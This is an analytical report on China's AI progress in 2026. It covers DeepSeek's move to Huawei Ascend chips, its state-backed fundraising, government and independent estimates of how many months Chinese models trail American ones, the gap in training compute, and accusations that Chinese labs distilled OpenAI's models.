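DeepSeek may also train its V5 model on Huawei chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a report in STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial outlet that cited several industry sources. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, adds that DeepSeek would mainly use the Ascend 950. Ritwik Gupta, a Berkeley researcher, told the FT in 2025 that Huawei's catching up was "a matter of time", and he may prove right. But DeepSeek had also planned to train R2 on Ascend, so the plan for V5 is not yet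 evidence that the problems are solved.

### Making enough Ascend chips

Even if Ascend chips work well for training, Huawei has to get enough of them from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which manufactures them. Olcott reported in May 2025 on a chip plant that Huawei was developing in Shenzhen, which could make the company less dependent on SMIC. In December 2025, she reported on Chinese efforts to retrofit machines from ASML, a Dutch company whose equipment prints circuit patterns onto silicon. Export controls keep Chinese factories from buying ASML's best machines, but retrofitting lets them get more out of the ones they already have.

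Both stories are about chipmaking facilities and equipment, but a new building or an upgraded machine doesn't show how many working chips a factory makes. Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, according to Reuters, as cited by ChinaTalk.

### State money for DeepSeek in 2026

DeepSeek began looking for outside investors in April 2026. Insiders told 36Kr that the company wanted to train larger models, recruit researchers and keep the ones it had, after several left for companies such as Tencent and ByteDance. The FT reported that Liang at first wanted to raise only a nominal sum to set a price for the company, which would put a value on his employees' stock options and make the employees harder to poach.

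Reports of the fundraising quote both the sum raised and the valuation, which are easy to confuse. The sum raised is the money investors pay in, while the much larger valuation is what the whole company would be worth at the price they paid per share.

The Information (2026) reported the first talks, at a valuation above $10bn. In May the FT, citing four people, reported that the "Big Fund", the state's main vehicle for investing in chips, was in talks to lead the round. The story was not credited to Olcott. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, instead named China's national AI fund, which has 60bn yuan of capital and counts the Big Fund as its main backer.

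The first round of DeepSeek's fundraising closed in June (Li, 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*), and a second closed in October. An earlier figure of 80bn yuan was the original target for the October round, so it should not be added to the total (EconoTimes, 2026, *DeepSeek Financing Reaches 100 Billion Yuan After Fundraising Goal Rises*).

| 2026 | Source | Sum sought or raised | Valuation |
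|---|---|---|---|
| April, in talks | The Information | – | more than $10bn |
| May, in talks | Financial Times | – | about $45bn, up from $20bn |
| May, in talks | Quartz | $3bn to $4bn | up to $50bn |
| June, closed | Li | more than 50bn yuan ($7.4bn) | more than $50bn |
| October, closed | EconoTimes | 100bn yuan (about $15bn) | – |

DeepSeek raised about 150bn yuan (about $22bn) in the two rounds. The state's share is less clear. In June, Liang put in a controlling share, and the top backers were Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to Dina (2026) in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. The Big Fund therefore does not seem to have led that round, despite the talks in May. The state was more visible in October, when The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* listed some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors.

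DeepSeek was already famous, so these investors took much less risk than the funds described by Olcott and Wang had been unwilling to take. Liang could also bargain in a way most founders could not. Two of 36Kr's sources said that before the fundraising opened, he turned down a large company that wanted a 20% stake.

DeepSeek's shortage of Nvidia chips gave it reason enough to turn to Huawei, and it had released its Ascend software before the October round closed. The reports that it would train V5 on Ascend came less than two weeks after news of the closing, but that timing does not show that state investors asked for this.

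## How far Chinese models trail American ones

There is no known estimate by Olcott of how many months Chinese models trail American ones. Her stories give the opinions of people she interviewed and rankings, such as a user ranking that put 01.ai joint third in October 2024. Aigazine relays benchmark data from the Financial Times in which the best Chinese models' scores rose from the mid-40s to the high 60s between 2024 and early 2026, while American models' scores rose from the low 50s to the low 70s. It doesn't name the FT article's author, so there is no reason to credit the figures to Olcott. Estimates in months come mostly from organisations that test models.

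### How to calculate a lag

A lag is the time between an American model reaching a level of capability and a Chinese model matching it. Analysts calculate it by comparing a Chinese model's release date with that of the earliest equally good American model, but the hard part is deciding which model that is.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. OpenAI had released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 5 December. The lag was therefore 130 days if R1 only matched o1-preview, or 46 days if it matched the full o1.

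The measured lag also depends on the day it is calculated, because it grows until a better Chinese model is released. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one scale on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. A Qwen3 model that Alibaba released on 25 July 2025 scored 145.3, just above the 144.0 of a Gemini 2.5 Pro version that Google had announced exactly four months earlier. In mid-December the highest Chinese score was still 145.3, below the 146.8 that OpenAI's o3 had reached eight months earlier, in April.

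Epoch AI's margin of error runs from 144.5 to 148.8 for o3 and from 141.9 to 148.4 for Qwen3, so the two models may have been equally good. If so, Alibaba matched o3 in July, little more than three months after its release.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

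CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. CAISI used a method from exam design called item response theory. Each model i has a capability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δⱼ − θᵢ)).

CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, which lets it compare models that took different tests. It then rescales capability so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and V4-Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The American model closest to V4-Pro was GPT-5, which came out about eight months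 earlier.

DeepSeek's own test results suggest a much shorter lag. CAISI interprets them as showing that V4 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek claimed slightly less, acknowledging that V4 trailed GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The disagreement is largely about which tests to count. In a mathematics competition, V4-Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. V4-Pro scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on ARC-AGI-2, a mostly secret set of abstract puzzles, and 44% to 78% on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language. Developers can train on public test questions, even by accident, so the private tests are better evidence of general ability. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results. But it gives five fields equal weight, so someone who mainly wants help with mathematics would find V4 much less than eight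 months behind the frontier. It also estimated V4's score on one cybersecurity test from only some of the tasks.

The eight-month result is weak evidence that Chinese models are losing ground, although The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* presents it as a sign of that. Eight months is close to Epoch AI's long-run average, and CAISI itself described a lead of roughly eight months as typical. The next result was a shorter lag of six months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June by the Beijing company Z.ai, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. In cybersecurity it was similar to Opus 4.6, from February. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

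The UK's AI Security Institute got a similar result for cybersecurity. It found that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro were four to seven months behind closed models, while open-weight models had been six to ten months behind through most of 2025 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). The gap was longer on tasks with many steps.

Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8tn parameters, on 16 July and published 35 benchmark results. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). K3 also came third, behind Fable 5 and Sol, on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) talked about K3 narrowing the gap within "weeks".

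K3 did worse at hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a test based on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average. The institutes didn't say how many months K3 lags, and they tested only cybersecurity, so the results don't contradict the Artificial Analysis ranking.

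There are fewer estimates for the autumn. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash, but no government test of either has been found. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and named a crackdown on distillation among the causes.

| Date | Source | Comparison | Lag |
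|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | V4-Pro and US models | about 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models | about 6 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI, in Clark | Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity only | 4 to 7 months |
| November 2026 | Ahmed | Chinese and rival models | up to 9 months |

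Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. In May 2026 Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but this comparison leaves out closed Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* repeats the same number from a report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a range of three to 12 months, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), which carries a Chinese translation of the think tank's report.

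Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage rather than in months. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3%. These figures do not form a single series, and they cannot be converted into months without knowing the tests behind them. For example, V4-Pro scored 3% below GPT-5.5 in the mathematics competition and 42% below it on ARC-AGI-2. The wording of a prompt can also change a score by as much as the reported gap. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

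### The gap in compute

The difference in training compute is much larger than a lag of six or eight months suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, its best model of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 16 times as much. Its estimate for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is 5 × 10²⁶, about 120 times as much. Yet Grok 4 scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's index, only 2.3 points above Kimi K2 Thinking's 145.1.

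V4-Pro narrowed this difference somewhat. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. For V4-Pro, that is 6 × 49bn × 33tn, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a seventh of the estimate for GPT-5, which CAISI found to be equal to V4.

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s made up about a third of China's compute, which implies a national total equivalent to around two million H100s. Most of that is not available for any one training run, because companies also need chips to serve users and test ideas.

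Spending is a less direct measure of the gap. When DeepSeek became famous, private investment in AI was 12 times as large in the United States as in China, according to Fortune (2026). The 2026 edition of the Stanford index puts the American figure at $285.9bn. Private investment is a rough guide to compute, since it can miss Chinese state money and, in both countries, data centres that large companies pay for out of revenue.

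The lag can be short despite a large gap in compute because the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling. OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train the original GPT-4. DeepSeek used about a sixth as many to train the March 2025 version of V3, which scored 11 points higher on Epoch AI's index. A company that follows two years later can use the better methods developed in the meantime, many of them published.

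A simple model shows how compute turns into time. Suppose that the leader has r times the follower's compute, that both use equally good methods, and that the leader's "effective" compute (the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) grows by a factor of g each year. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

lag = ln r / ln g years.

If each year the leader's compute quadruples and methods become three times as efficient, g is 12. These growth rates are only illustrative. The fourfold disadvantage that DeepSeek has acknowledged would then mean a lag of about 6.7 months, and a 16-fold disadvantage would mean about 13. The lag grows slowly as r increases because it depends on the logarithm of r. If Chinese companies' compute grew more slowly than that of American ones, r would rise every year, and so would the lag.

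In the model, each side has to discover everything by itself. In practice, a follower knows which ideas worked for the leader and may be able to learn directly from the leader's AI model.

### Distillation and GPT-6 Astra

A lab distils a rival's model by sending it many prompts, collecting the answers and any visible reasoning, and training its own model to produce similar ones. This gives the lab worked examples that would otherwise take a lot of compute and labour to create.

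On 30 September 2026, OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). Four weeks later, The Information's *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs* extended the accusation to DeepSeek, reporting that both companies had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September. According to Reuters' *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), The Information cited people with direct knowledge, and its report concerned Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash update of 17 October.

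The timing is consistent with copying, because six weeks is enough to collect answers and adjust an existing model. It is not enough to pre-train a new model of V3's size, since pre-training V3 took DeepSeek almost eight weeks. But IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) notes that there is no public technical evidence for the allegations, which came from anonymous sources and American AI companies. OpenAI can see suspicious accounts in its own records, but it cannot tell from them what a customer did with the answers. OpenAI also benefits if lawmakers believe that its rivals are copying its models.

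Even if the October report is entirely right, distilling Astra cannot explain the results of V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, which all came out before Astra. Their developers could have distilled older models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American companies were helping to supply the training data. That conclusion is probably too broad for V4. Its answers may owe something to American models, but its developer could not have copied its more efficient attention layers from a chatbot's replies.

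Distillation could also leave a model weaker at some tasks than others. The Decoder suggests this may be why K3 was so far behind at hacking. That would make sense if American companies block most requests for working attacks, leaving a distiller with few examples to learn from. But weaker training on long tasks would produce the same pattern, and the test results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

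How much distillation matters will become clearer if American companies manage to stop it. Labs that depend on copying should then fall further behind, while those that mainly use their own methods should trail by roughly as much as they do now.

### Models that nobody outside can use

CAISI's comparison for V4 counts only publicly released models. American companies sometimes use their best models internally for months or share them with only a few customers, so the true lag is probably longer than the one measured from public releases. If an American company holds a model back for three months and a Chinese company releases its equivalent immediately, a measured lag of eight months is really 11. Chinese companies can hold models back too, which would shorten the true lag.

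CAISI's GLM-5.2 report includes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. Leaving it out would change little on PortBench, where it scored 80% and the publicly available GPT-5.5 scored 78%. It would make more difference on the test of attacking Chrome's software, where Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%.

### Whether adoption matters more

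Some analysts think the focus on the frontier is misplaced. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a Chinese theory that a country wins by using AI everywhere and improving it through use. The commission leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or adopted it because it lacked chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's interest in other kinds of progress to both constraints and government policy. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, adds that China has dozens of capable developers, so it does not depend on any one of them.

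An eight-month lag does not matter to many customers if the model can already do their work. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy, mainly because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier. Price comparisons can exaggerate the savings. Huxiu reports that the Center for a New American Security found Chinese models up to 17 times cheaper than similar American ones on platforms such as OpenRouter. But when CAISI compared the cost of completing whole tasks, V4-Pro ranged from 53% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini to 41% more expensive.

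A developer also gains less from adoption when its model is open-weight. A company that runs V4 on its own servers pays DeepSeek nothing and sends it no data, so DeepSeek learns little from that use. Adoption does not make up for weaker capability in work where being first matters most, such as finding a software flaw before someone else does. The adoption argument is therefore strong for ordinary business use but weak for cybersecurity, where the measured gap between K3 and the best American models was also large.

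### What interviews add to measurements

Model developers' views of the gap sometimes differ from benchmark results. Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders at 20% and called even that "very optimistic", according to Egypt Independent. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, was another Chinese developer who doubted that the gap was closing. Both are well informed and have no obvious reason to belittle their own work, although warning about scarce chips and capital may help them obtain more of both.

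A benchmark can check such opinions only once there is a model to test. Olcott and Wu reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek's next model was late after a failed run on Huawei's chips, and CAISI could not test V4 until the following April. On Epoch AI's index, the top Chinese score barely moved from July to December 2025 while the top American score rose from about 147 to 154, which fits their report. The index doesn't show why Chinese progress stalled, and DeepSeek's failed run cannot fully account for it, because the flat scores include models from Alibaba and Moonshot, which had no part in that run.
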